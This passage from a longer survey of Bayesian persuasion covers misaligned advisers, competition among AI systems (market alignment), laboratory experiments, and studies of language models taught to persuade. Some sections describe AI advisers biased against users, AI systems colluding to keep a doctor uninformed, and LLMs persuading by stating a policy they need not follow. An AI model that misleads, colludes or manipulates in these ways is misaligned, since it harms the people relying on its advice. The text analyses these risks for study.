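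The dealers don't need to coordinate. Suppose each recommends every good car and, independently of the other, 65% of the bad ones. About 3/7 of the bad cars then get both recommendations. The buyer insists on two recommendations, buys 300 good cars and 300 bad ones, and earns 0, as she did with one dealer. Neither dealer can sell more by changing his policy. Each is less honest than a lone dealer would be, because the other filters out some of the bad cars.

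If she assumed that each dealer still recommended only 3/7 of the bad cars, she would conclude from two recommendations that a car had a 70% chance of being good, when the true chance is 50%.

### What to infer from conflicting reports

Opposed interests help the decision maker less when senders offer claims instead of evidence. If lying carries no penalty, two senders who want opposite decisions convey nothing, since each will say whatever favours him. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies the intermediate case, where senders can lie but the penalty grows as a report gets further from the truth.

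Suppose the dealer and his rival each tell the buyer how much more or less than its asking price a car is worth. Values are spread symmetrically around the price, and she wants every car worth more than it costs. Getting his way is worth £1,000 to each man, and a report that is wrong by £*x* costs him £*x* in effort or reputation. In Vaccari's equilibria each sender either tells the truth or exaggerates in his own favour, so the buyer can draw several conclusions:

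- If even the rival says that a car is worth more than its price, it is.
- If the reports conflict, at least one man is lying, and the true value lies between the two figures.
- Neither man will spend more than £1,000 on a lie. If the dealer says +£900 and the rival says −£300, the car is worth at least −£100 and at most +£700 relative to its price.

Deciding whom to believe is harder. In Vaccari's model, when the senders are evenly matched, the buyer follows the more extreme report. If the car's value is more than £500 above or below its price, a lie big enough to change her decision would cost too much, so both men tell the truth. If the car is worth £250 more than its price, each man tells the truth half the time. When he lies, the dealer says the car is worth between £250 and £750 more than its price, and the rival says it is worth between £250 and £750 less.

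But these figures don't support the buyer's rule. Out of 1,000 such cars, the rival lies about 500. The dealer tells the truth about 250 of those, and the rival's lie is always the more extreme report, since it wouldn't work otherwise. Both men lie about the other 250, and each goes further in half of the cases. The more extreme report is therefore wrong for 375 of the 500 cars in dispute. By the same calculation, it is never right in more than half of the disputes, whatever the car is worth. A buyer who applied Bayes' rule to these lying rates would side with the milder report, and the senders would then have to change their behaviour. The example explains why arguments between advocates escalate, but it doesn't justify treating a bolder claim as more honest.

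Vaccari also describes equilibria in which the buyer always decides correctly. In one, she buys only if the dealer claims the car is worth at least £1,000 more than its price. He would lose more than he could gain by making that claim about a car not worth its price. Vaccari considers this outcome fragile. If both men reported +£400, the buyer would have to refuse the car, even though the rival's admission showed that it was worth buying. A buyer who could commit to the threshold would avoid this problem and wouldn't need the rival, but she would have to know how much the dealer loses by lying.

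### Alignment through competition

The rival protects the buyer because he opposes the dealer on a single yes-or-no question. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a similar effect protects someone who consults several AI systems about decisions with many options. In their model, each provider commits to a rule for how its system converses. The user knows these rules, talks to the systems and then acts.

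Their central condition is called approximate market alignment. Let *u* be the user's payoff and U₁, …, Uₖ the payoffs of the *k* systems, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

|*w*₁U₁ + … + *w*ₖUₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε.

The systems' biases only have to cancel out in some weighted average, so each system's aims can be far from the user's. She doesn't need to know the weights.

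The paper's motivating case is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients need drug A and 700 need drug B, and that the doctor scores 1 for each patient who gets the right drug. Company A's system also gets 1 for each correct prescription, plus 3 for each prescription of drug A, right or wrong. Company B's system has the same preferences with drug B in place of drug A. (Scaling these payoffs to run from 0 to 1 would not change the argument.)

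Both systems are badly misaligned. If the doctor consults only A's system, it recommends drug A for the 300 patients who need it and for 300 who don't. She then gets 700 prescriptions right, the same number as if she gave everyone drug B. B's system alone would give her no information. But the average of the two systems' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus a constant 1.5 per patient, so the condition holds exactly.

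| What the doctor learns | Correct prescriptions | Payoff of A's system | Payoff of B's system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 700 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Only what A's system would tell her on its own | 700 | 2,500 | 1,900 | 4,400 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,900 | 3,100 | 5,000 |

The two systems' total is always 3,000 plus twice the number of correct prescriptions. If the doctor gets fewer than 1,000 right, the total is below the 5,000 they would get under full disclosure, so at least one system gets less than it would under full disclosure. Either system can bring about full disclosure by itself, so the system that gets less will do so. So in every equilibrium, all 1,000 patients get the right drug.

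The companies' biases needn't be equally strong. If A's system got 6 for each prescription of drug A, a weight of 1/3 on A's system and 2/3 on B's would balance them. But the condition fails for two dealers on commission, because both gain from a sale whether or not the car is good, so no weighted average of their payoffs depends on the car's quality. It also fails for the dealer and his rival, who care only about whether she buys, yet they ended up disclosing everything. Market alignment is therefore sufficient for protection but not necessary.

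### Three theorems

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user behaves and in what else has to be true.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Her payoff in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every system and responds as well as possible | One aligned system could teach her the best action | At least what an aligned system would give her, minus 2ε |
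| States her own estimates honestly in each round, then usually but not always picks the best option | Her information and the systems' information are substitutes | At least the payoff from pooling all their information, minus 2ε and two further error terms |
| Evaluates every system, then uses only the best one | None | At least what an aligned system would give her, minus 2ε |

The first theorem generalizes the drug example. Under its further assumption, it doesn't matter which system discloses, because the user does the same thing once she knows the best action. The error counts twice because the weighted average can differ from her payoff both in the equilibrium and in the alternative where one system discloses.

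The second theorem covers a user who can learn only roughly how good each option is. Information is a substitute, loosely speaking, if the user's own knowledge adds less once she has the systems' knowledge. One of the additional error terms reflects that she sometimes chooses a worse option, and it is at most log(number of options)/λ, where λ measures how sharply she favours the better ones. The other reflects what the conversation fails to convey, and it shrinks extremely slowly. With two options and perfect market alignment, the bound guarantees a payoff within 0.2 of the ideal only after more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation. The theorem therefore offers no practical assurance, though real conversations may well do better than the bound.

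The third theorem is the most useful for someone choosing a provider. A provider that the user has passed over still has a stake in what she does, and it can win her over by offering the conversation rule that an aligned system would use. If her payoff were more than 2ε below what that rule would give her, at least one provider would prefer to make the offer. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) also finds that two senders are enough for full disclosure when the receiver hears only one of them. According to Collina and colleagues, that result requires each sender to have some chance of being perfectly aligned, while their own result does not.

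### Can a mixture of models match a person?

Collina and colleagues tested the central condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they represented the user with scores that the language model GPT-4.1 mini gave 1,000 scenarios, from 0 to 100, under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense. They then reworded the prompt in 100 ways to represent 100 imperfect attempts at alignment. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the average human rating of each film represented the user, and 100 prompts again represented the AI systems.

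They fitted non-negative weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 systems available, the best weighted combination's mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single system's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. Weights that also had to add up to 1 gave reductions of 52% and 71%. The best combinations used only about 18 of the 100 systems on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Prompts based on six characters, such as a utilitarian or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

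The OpinionQA experiment used survey questions from the Pew Research Center to compare nine language models with individual people, 50 from each survey panel. The best weighted combination of models again came closer to a person's answers than the best single model, and the error generally fell as the number of models grew.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts, but they don't show that the theorems' condition holds. The theorems limit the largest error over the outcomes that matter, while the experiments measure the average error, which can be small even when the error about one dangerous option is large. The 100 systems in the first two tests were also all the same language model, given different instructions. A simple average of them did worse than the best single system on MovieLens, so their errors did not just cancel out.

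Another simulation covered the game in which the user picks one system, with up to six senders and a single message. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum and sometimes equalled it. Adding a second sender usually improved her payoff significantly.

### A response rule for rival sellers

So far every sender has known the same facts, but rival sellers usually know only about their own goods. Suppose two dealers each have one car, the buyer wants at most one, and each car is good with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If both dealers were honest, she would buy a good car whenever there was one, and her expected payoff would be 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

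Competition alone does not make dealers honest. If both dealers are honest, each sells whenever only his car is good and half the time when both are, for a total of 21% + 4.5% = 25.5% of the time. If one dealer instead recommends his car whenever it is good and 3/7 of the time when it is bad, he never sells when his honest rival's car is good, but he sells 60% of the time when it is bad, or 42% of the time overall.

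Suppose the buyer picks the car more likely to be good and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) shows that honesty is then an equilibrium exactly when both cars are good at least twice as often as either one alone is. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) finds that similar sellers disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many sellers.

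The buyer can do better by committing to a randomised response before the dealers choose their policies, much as she could with one dealer. In the simplest of Teja and colleagues' rules, she buys car A with probability

P(only A is good) + ½ P(both are good),

buys car B by the same formula, and otherwise buys nothing. Because her posteriors average out to her prior, dealer A sells 25.5% of the time whatever he discloses. He therefore has nothing to gain by misleading her. If both dealers are honest, she earns the full 0.51, so the commitment costs her nothing. A version for any number of dealers chooses equally among those whose cars are good.

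However, a dealer who can't gain by misleading her doesn't lose by it either. If both stay silent, she buys one of the cars 51% of the time without knowing anything about it and loses an average of 0.20. Teja and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out such equilibria. Squaring the two probabilities in the formula makes full disclosure each dealer's only best policy, whatever the other does, and the squared rule still meets their conditions.

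Like the rules for a single dealer, these rules work only if the buyer can see the dealers' policies and stick to her commitment. Teja and colleagues also assume that no dealer has inside knowledge of another dealer's car, and they don't address what happens if the buyer's estimates are slightly wrong.

### When several senders are no better than one

Collusion can undo the protection in the drug example. Suppose A's system gets 6 for each prescription of drug A, while B's still gets 3 for each prescription of drug B. Without collusion, the doctor learns everything, and A's system gets 2,800 while B's gets 3,100. If B's system stays silent and A's misleads her as before, A's gets 4,300 and B's gets 1,900. A's side gains 1,500 and B's loses 1,200, so both would be better off if A's side paid B's 1,300 to stay silent. The doctor would be back to 700 correct prescriptions. She should therefore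 check whether her advisers can pay one another, as well as whether their interests conflict.

Senders can also fail her by ignoring each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3 and receives a payoff of 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor prefers convictions and the defence lawyer prefers acquittals, but their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones in the same way, and the judge acquits them all. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as without advice, whereas she would have received 2 if the lawyers had competed. A user could end up in the same position with AI systems whose developers never considered what rival systems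 would reveal.

A bias shared by all the senders is a more basic problem. Collina and colleagues suggest that market alignment may arise by itself if many developers try to match the user's preferences and make independent errors. By their formula, with two actions and two states, 254 such systems are enough to bring the error of a simple average down to 0.1 with 95% probability. But if every system also overvalues one of the two actions by 0.3, the average keeps an error of about 0.15 however many systems the decision maker adds. Models trained on the same data, or on each other's output, may well share such biases.

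Copied errors are harmful even when nobody is biased. Suppose a bad car costs the buyer 4 instead of 1, so she needs to be 80% sure a car is good before she buys it. She consults two honest mechanics, each of whom passes 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, a car that both pass is good with probability 0.90, and buying every such car earns her an average of 0.13 per car offered. If one mechanic copies the other, the probability is only 0.66, and a buyer who treats the two opinions as independent loses an average of 0.29 per car offered. Before she counts agreement as confirmation, she should check whether her advisers' errors are independent, for example by comparing their answers on cars whose condition she already knows.

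Finally, the guarantees describe equilibria, and real senders may never reach one. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems assume behaviour that may be computationally implausible. They cite a 2024 proof by Hossain and colleagues that, in the worst case, computing an equilibrium among several senders is intractable, and so is computing the receiver's best response to them. The theorems also assume that each provider commits to a fixed conversation rule, which fits a model with frozen weights better than an agent that remembers its users and adapts to them. Using only the best of several systems makes the user's task easier, because she has to measure only how well she does with each one, but the providers still have to reach an equilibrium. In the simulations they did so by taking turns to make better offers, but those games had at most six senders and a few possible states.

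## How real people and AI systems depart from the models

The theory assumes that the buyer applies Bayes' rule without error and that the dealer finds the best policy available to him. People in laboratory experiments do neither reliably. The theory still predicts fairly well what makes senders reveal more or less, but its exact figures don't match how people behave, and some of its reassuring results for the buyer hold less well.

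### Persuasion in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) had 384 students play a game very close to the car market. In the design, described in the working paper (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019), a ball is drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a good car, with a prior of one third.

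The sender first announced a policy by setting a slider for each colour. He then learned the colour and could secretly change the policy. The message followed the announced policy with a known probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, which measured his level of commitment. In half the sessions he could say anything, while in the other half he could stay silent but could not name the wrong colour. Each student kept one role for 25 rounds, with changing partners, and the results come from the last ten rounds.

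The table shows how much senders revealed, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess an ideal Bayesian would make from the messages. The correlation is 0 if the messages reveal nothing useful and 1 if they reveal everything.

| Chance that the announced policy applies | Free messages: theory | Free messages: observed | Only true messages: theory | Only true messages: observed |
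|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made senders reveal more when they could lie and less when they couldn't. The theory also predicts that fully committed senders will reveal the same amount under both rules, but they revealed far more when they had to tell the truth.

Many senders behaved as if they had no power to commit. At 80% commitment, about 30% of the strategies under free messages amounted to announcing "red" for every ball, which would not persuade a Bayesian. Under the truth rule, about 33% revealed the colour every time. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, though they can't tell whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers. A rule against false statements may therefore protect a buyer better than the theory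 suggests if the dealer is inexperienced, but a dealer who has learned which truths to leave out can still sell her 300 bad cars.

In another treatment, the receiver earned only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so she needed to be 75% sure before that guess was worthwhile. The gap between the average Bayesian belief in red after a red ball and after a blue ball rose from 0.30 to 0.42, while the theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Real senders do give stronger evidence to a buyer who demands it, but she should expect a smaller improvement than the theory predicts.

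### How receivers react to words and to silence

Seventy other students played a simpler version with full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the evidence made red more likely than not, and 11% of the time when it made red less likely. A Bayesian would have guessed red 100% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

Suppose a car buyer responded at these two rates. Her purchases would be the same as if she bought 11% of cars and refused 43% regardless of what she heard, and responded perfectly to advice on the remaining 46%. Advice would therefore be worth 46% as much to her as to an ideal buyer, so the dealer who recommends 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones would add 0.06 per car to her payoff instead of 0.13. Knowing his policy would still protect her from harm, because her tendency to buy or refuse some cars regardless of advice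 would lower her payoff just as much without him.

But the receivers also reacted to the words themselves. When the evidence made red less likely than not, they guessed red 21% of the time if the message was "red" and 5% if it was "blue". This does break the no-harm theorem. A dealer who calls every car good leaves the buyer's probability at 0.30, but if she bought 21% of the time, she would buy 210 cars in 1,000 and lose 84 in total. If he called every car bad and she bought 5% of the time, she would buy 50 and lose 20. A company can avoid this mistake by having software apply the purchasing rule to the dealer's record, since the arithmetic is the same whatever words he uses.

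Earlier experiments with cheap talk had similar results. Fréchette and colleagues cite a 1999 market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which the theory predicted no trade whether or not sellers could talk. Talk led to additional trade, partly because buyers were too credulous. The prediction that a dealer who is free to say anything will sell no cars therefore understates the risk to real buyers.

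Receivers did understand that an announcement means little if the sender can take it back. Under free messages, more receivers guessed red after a "red" message that looked persuasive under the announced policy than after one that looked unpersuasive. The difference was 40 percentage points with full commitment, but only 6 points when the policy applied 20% of the time. For silence under the truth rule, the differences were 56 and 14 points.

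Hesitant receivers also change what the sender should do. A buyer who thinks a recommended car is exactly 50% likely to be good may not buy it, so a dealer gains by making his recommendations more convincing. Fréchette and colleagues estimated a committed sender's most profitable policy against their actual receivers. It scores 0.60 on their information measure, compared with 0.50 in theory, which means calling about 37% of blue balls red instead of half. The 3/7 policy is therefore slightly too dishonest for real buyers, but the dealer's best policy still recommends some bad cars along with the good ones.

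Silence can also mislead people. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a simple disclosure game showed good news and hid bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who withheld more did so in line with their beliefs.

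In the car example, values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and dealers can document them at no cost. If buyers pay 20 for a car without a certificate, every dealer with a car worth less than 20 withholds the certificate, and buyers overpay for those cars by 10 on average. The other 80% of dealers still show their certificates. The unravelling argument therefore still holds in part, and a buyer can correct her error by learning what the undocumented cars she bought were worth.

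### Small mistakes

In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) study how much a sender can gain or lose when the decision maker's choices are only approximately optimal. In their model, she may take any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best one. In the car market, where buying is worth 2*p* − 1, a buyer with γ = 0.1 might buy at a posterior of 0.45 or refuse at 0.55.

| Largest mistake γ | Cars sold per 1,000 if her mistakes favour the dealer | Her payoff | Cars sold if her mistakes hurt him | Her payoff |
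|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 612 | −0.01 | 588 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 667 | −0.07 | 545 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 750 | −0.15 | 500 | 0.10 |

Chen and Lin prove in general that small mistakes by the receiver change the sender's best payoff only slightly, provided that each action is the uniquely best one in some state. Their proof adjusts the sender's policy to allow for the mistakes. For example, a dealer who sells 667 cars to a lenient buyer could stop recommending 67 of the bad ones, and an exact Bayesian would then buy the other 600, so the buyer's leniency gained him at most 67 sales. If the condition fails, small mistakes can greatly reduce the sender's payoff. In one of their examples, the sender needs an action that is never strictly better for the receiver than the alternative, so she can always refuse it, and the sender's payoff drops from one half to zero.

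The no-harm theorem still holds in the same approximate form. If her response to each message is within γ of optimal, advice can lower her payoff by at most γ relative to having no advice. A posterior that is wrong by ε lowers her payoff by at most 2ε. These bounds cover errors in arithmetic and slightly wrong beliefs about a policy, but not a buyer who believes everything a dealer says.

People who learn from experience may be easier to exploit. Chen and Lin show that a sender can always do almost as well against a learning algorithm as against a Bayesian, and they give an example in which the sender does much better. The car dealer can't gain this way if the buyer's learning at least keeps her from losing money on average. Suppose she follows his advice until her running total falls to zero. He tells the truth about 1,000 cars and sells the 300 good ones, which earns her 300. He then recommends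 every car, so she loses an average of 0.4 per car and stops after another 750. He has sold 1,050 of the 1,750 cars, which is again 60%.

### Treating related facts as unrelated

A decision maker can also do her sums correctly with a faulty picture of how facts go together. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, model a company that wants to pursue profitable projects and a consultant who wants it to pursue sustainable ones. In their example, 1,000 projects divide as follows:

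| | Profitable | Loss-making |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable | 150 | 200 |
| Unsustainable | 150 | 500 |

If the company knows this table, the consultant can get all 350 sustainable projects approved by also recommending 50 that are unsustainable but profitable. Half of the recommended projects then make money, which is just enough to persuade the company. The company decides correctly 700 times in 1,000, no better than if it had rejected everything.

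Now suppose the company knows that 35% of projects are sustainable and 30% are profitable, but treats the two facts as unrelated. It then believes that only 105 of the sustainable projects are profitable, so the consultant has to add 108 profitable projects instead of 50 to convince it. This error leaves the company better off. It now decides correctly 758 times, and the share of decisions that suit the consultant falls from 95% to 89%.

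The same ignorance can hurt the company if the facts are related in the opposite way. If the totals stay the same but only 50 of the sustainable projects are profitable, the company still believes that 105 are. The consultant can now recommend those 50 along with 129 loss-making ones, and the company expects half of them to make money when only 28% will. It makes 621 correct decisions, fewer than the 700 it would have made without advice. Senkov and Kerman prove that ignoring the relation helps the receiver exactly when it leads the receiver to underestimate how often both sides agree. A company that relies on such a consultant should therefore check how often sustainable projects have made money, rather than how often projects in general do.

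### Misjudging what an AI system would choose

A buyer who faces a possibly hostile adviser must estimate numerically how aligned the adviser is. People seem likely to overestimate this for AI systems. In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people made choices about risk, waiting and sharing money, and in strategic games. They then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

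In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individuals also expected the model to choose much as they had. Experience with AI systems did not noticeably reduce this tendency or make the predictions more accurate. People projected their own choices onto other people to a similar degree but predicted other people's choices far better.

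He, Shorrer and Xia use a simple model to show how such beliefs lead to too much delegation. Suppose a user thinks that a system's choice lies halfway between what it would really choose and what she would want. She then expects half the true error and, if her loss grows with the square of the error, a quarter of the true loss. Say she would lose 1 on average by deciding for herself. If she would lose 5 by delegating, she expects to lose 1.25, so she decides for herself. If developers improve the system so that she would lose only 3, she expects to lose 0.75. She therefore delegates, and the improvement raises her actual loss from 1 to 3.

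He, Shorrer and Xia acknowledge that later models may match people's expectations more closely, but expect users' projection of their own preferences onto the models to last longer, because one answer can't suit users who want different things. A weighted mixture of several models may match a particular user's preferences more closely, but she could misjudge the mixture in the same way. The experiment concerns taste, so it doesn't measure how far people overestimate a system's honesty about facts.

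### Senders that learn

A misaligned sender can learn a policy close to its best one through repeated play. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) had two learning programs play a version of the car market in which a professor, the sender, recommends students to a recruiter. A third of the students are strong. The professor often settled on recommending all of the strong students and 45% of the weak ones, close to the 50% that is optimal in theory. It also often settled on the reverse code, recommending none of the strong students and 55% of the weak ones, and the recruiter learned to hire the students it didn't recommend. On average, the professor earned 0.54 per student and the recruiter 0.06, compared with 0.67 and 0 in theory.

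In a second simulation, the receiver moves around a grid and benefits only from collecting apples. The sender sees the whole grid and suggests moves. It may value apples, diamonds or both, and an angle measures how much its aims differ from the receiver's. At the start of each episode, the sender fixes how often it will suggest the receiver's best move rather than its own.

| Sender's aims | Receiver's reward if it sees about 10% of the grid | If it sees about 50% |
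|---|---|---|
| Identical (0°) | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 45° apart | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| 60° apart | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| Unrelated (90°) | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| Opposed (180°) | −6.2 | 31.8 |
| No sender | −20.8 | 11.7 |

A receiver with poor sight does much worse as its aims and the sender's diverge. Better sight greatly reduces the loss, because the receiver can act on what it sees and the sender has to offer more to be worth following. In the underlying theory, the sender helps just often enough to keep the receiver from ignoring it. If the receiver would earn 10 alone, 50 from good advice and −10 from advice that serves only the sender, the sender must give good advice a third of the time. If the receiver could earn 30 alone, the share rises to two-thirds. The threat of an inspection helped the car buyer in the same way.

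The figures for opposed aims aren't evidence that hostile advice is useful. Without advice, the receiver moves at random whenever it sees no apple, so the baseline is low. The sender can also only mix two plans and can't choose the most damaging direction at each step.

When Sreenivas and Larson let the sender charge for its advice, the price hurt the receiver more than deception did. Even a sender with the same aims as the receiver charged most of what its advice was worth, leaving the poorly sighted receiver with 6.3 instead of 53.7.

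### Language models as persuaders

Language models don't necessarily find the sender's best policy on their own. For example, the model that reported its confidence to win tasks bluffed less often than the theory predicts. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead taught language models to use Bayesian persuasion in ordinary dialogue.

In their method, the sender tells the receiver what policy to assume instead of committing to one. In the car market, a dealer might tell the buyer to assume that he would praise a bad car three times in seven. He then praises the car and shows her that its chance of being good is one half. The arithmetic is right, but nothing makes him follow the policy he described. A dealer who praises every car can say the same thing, and a buyer who believes him loses 0.4 per car. In theory, such a statement is cheap talk and should not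 persuade anyone.

When the payoffs were spelled out, messages from DeepSeek-V3.1 that included such calculations persuaded other language models 98% of the time over 100 scenarios, compared with 58% for simple persuasion. Training a very small model on about 1,700 successful examples per method raised its success rate from 51% to 95%, so a persuader needn't be large to use the technique.

He, Liu and colleagues also varied the calculations to see whether the receivers were checking them:

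| Calculation in the message | Receivers with instructions on Bayesian persuasion | Other receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% accepted | 55% accepted |
| Wrong | 56% | 26% |
| Irrelevant to the decision | 75% | 47% |

The receivers detected many errors, but irrelevant calculations persuaded them nearly as well as correct ones. Receivers with knowledge of the theory were easier to persuade than those without it, presumably because they applied Bayes' rule to a policy they had no reason to believe. Someone who uses a language model to screen offers should therefore have it identify what would expose a false policy before it calculates anything.

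Acceptance depended less on what the receiver could lose when the message told a story instead of showing calculations. When the possible loss tripled, acceptance fell from 96% to 31% for the version with calculations but only from 58% to 50% for the story, which makes the story more dangerous for large decisions. There is little evidence on people. In 63% of comparisons, 25 AI researchers preferred the Bayesian messages, but they were judging the messages and had nothing at stake.

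### Changed opinions and harmful decisions

A shift in people's opinions is weak evidence about whether they will make harmful decisions. Suppose a chatbot moves its users' opinions by 1 percentage point on average. The car buyer buys only when her probability that the car is good reaches one half, so a 1-point shift doesn't affect her decision if she starts at 30%, but if she starts at 49.5% it leads her to buy, and she loses money if the car is bad. An average can also hide a few large changes, since an average shift of 1 point across 100 people could come from one person moving 100 points. A chatbot that argues about politics also differs from the dealer because it has no private knowledge comparable to his, and its users have opinions of their own and lose nothing by changing them.

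Measuring harm also requires a standard for what would have been better for the person, which a change in political opinion doesn't provide. An experimenter would have to give people decisions with real consequences, give the adviser information they lack, and compare their results with those of people who had an honest adviser or none.
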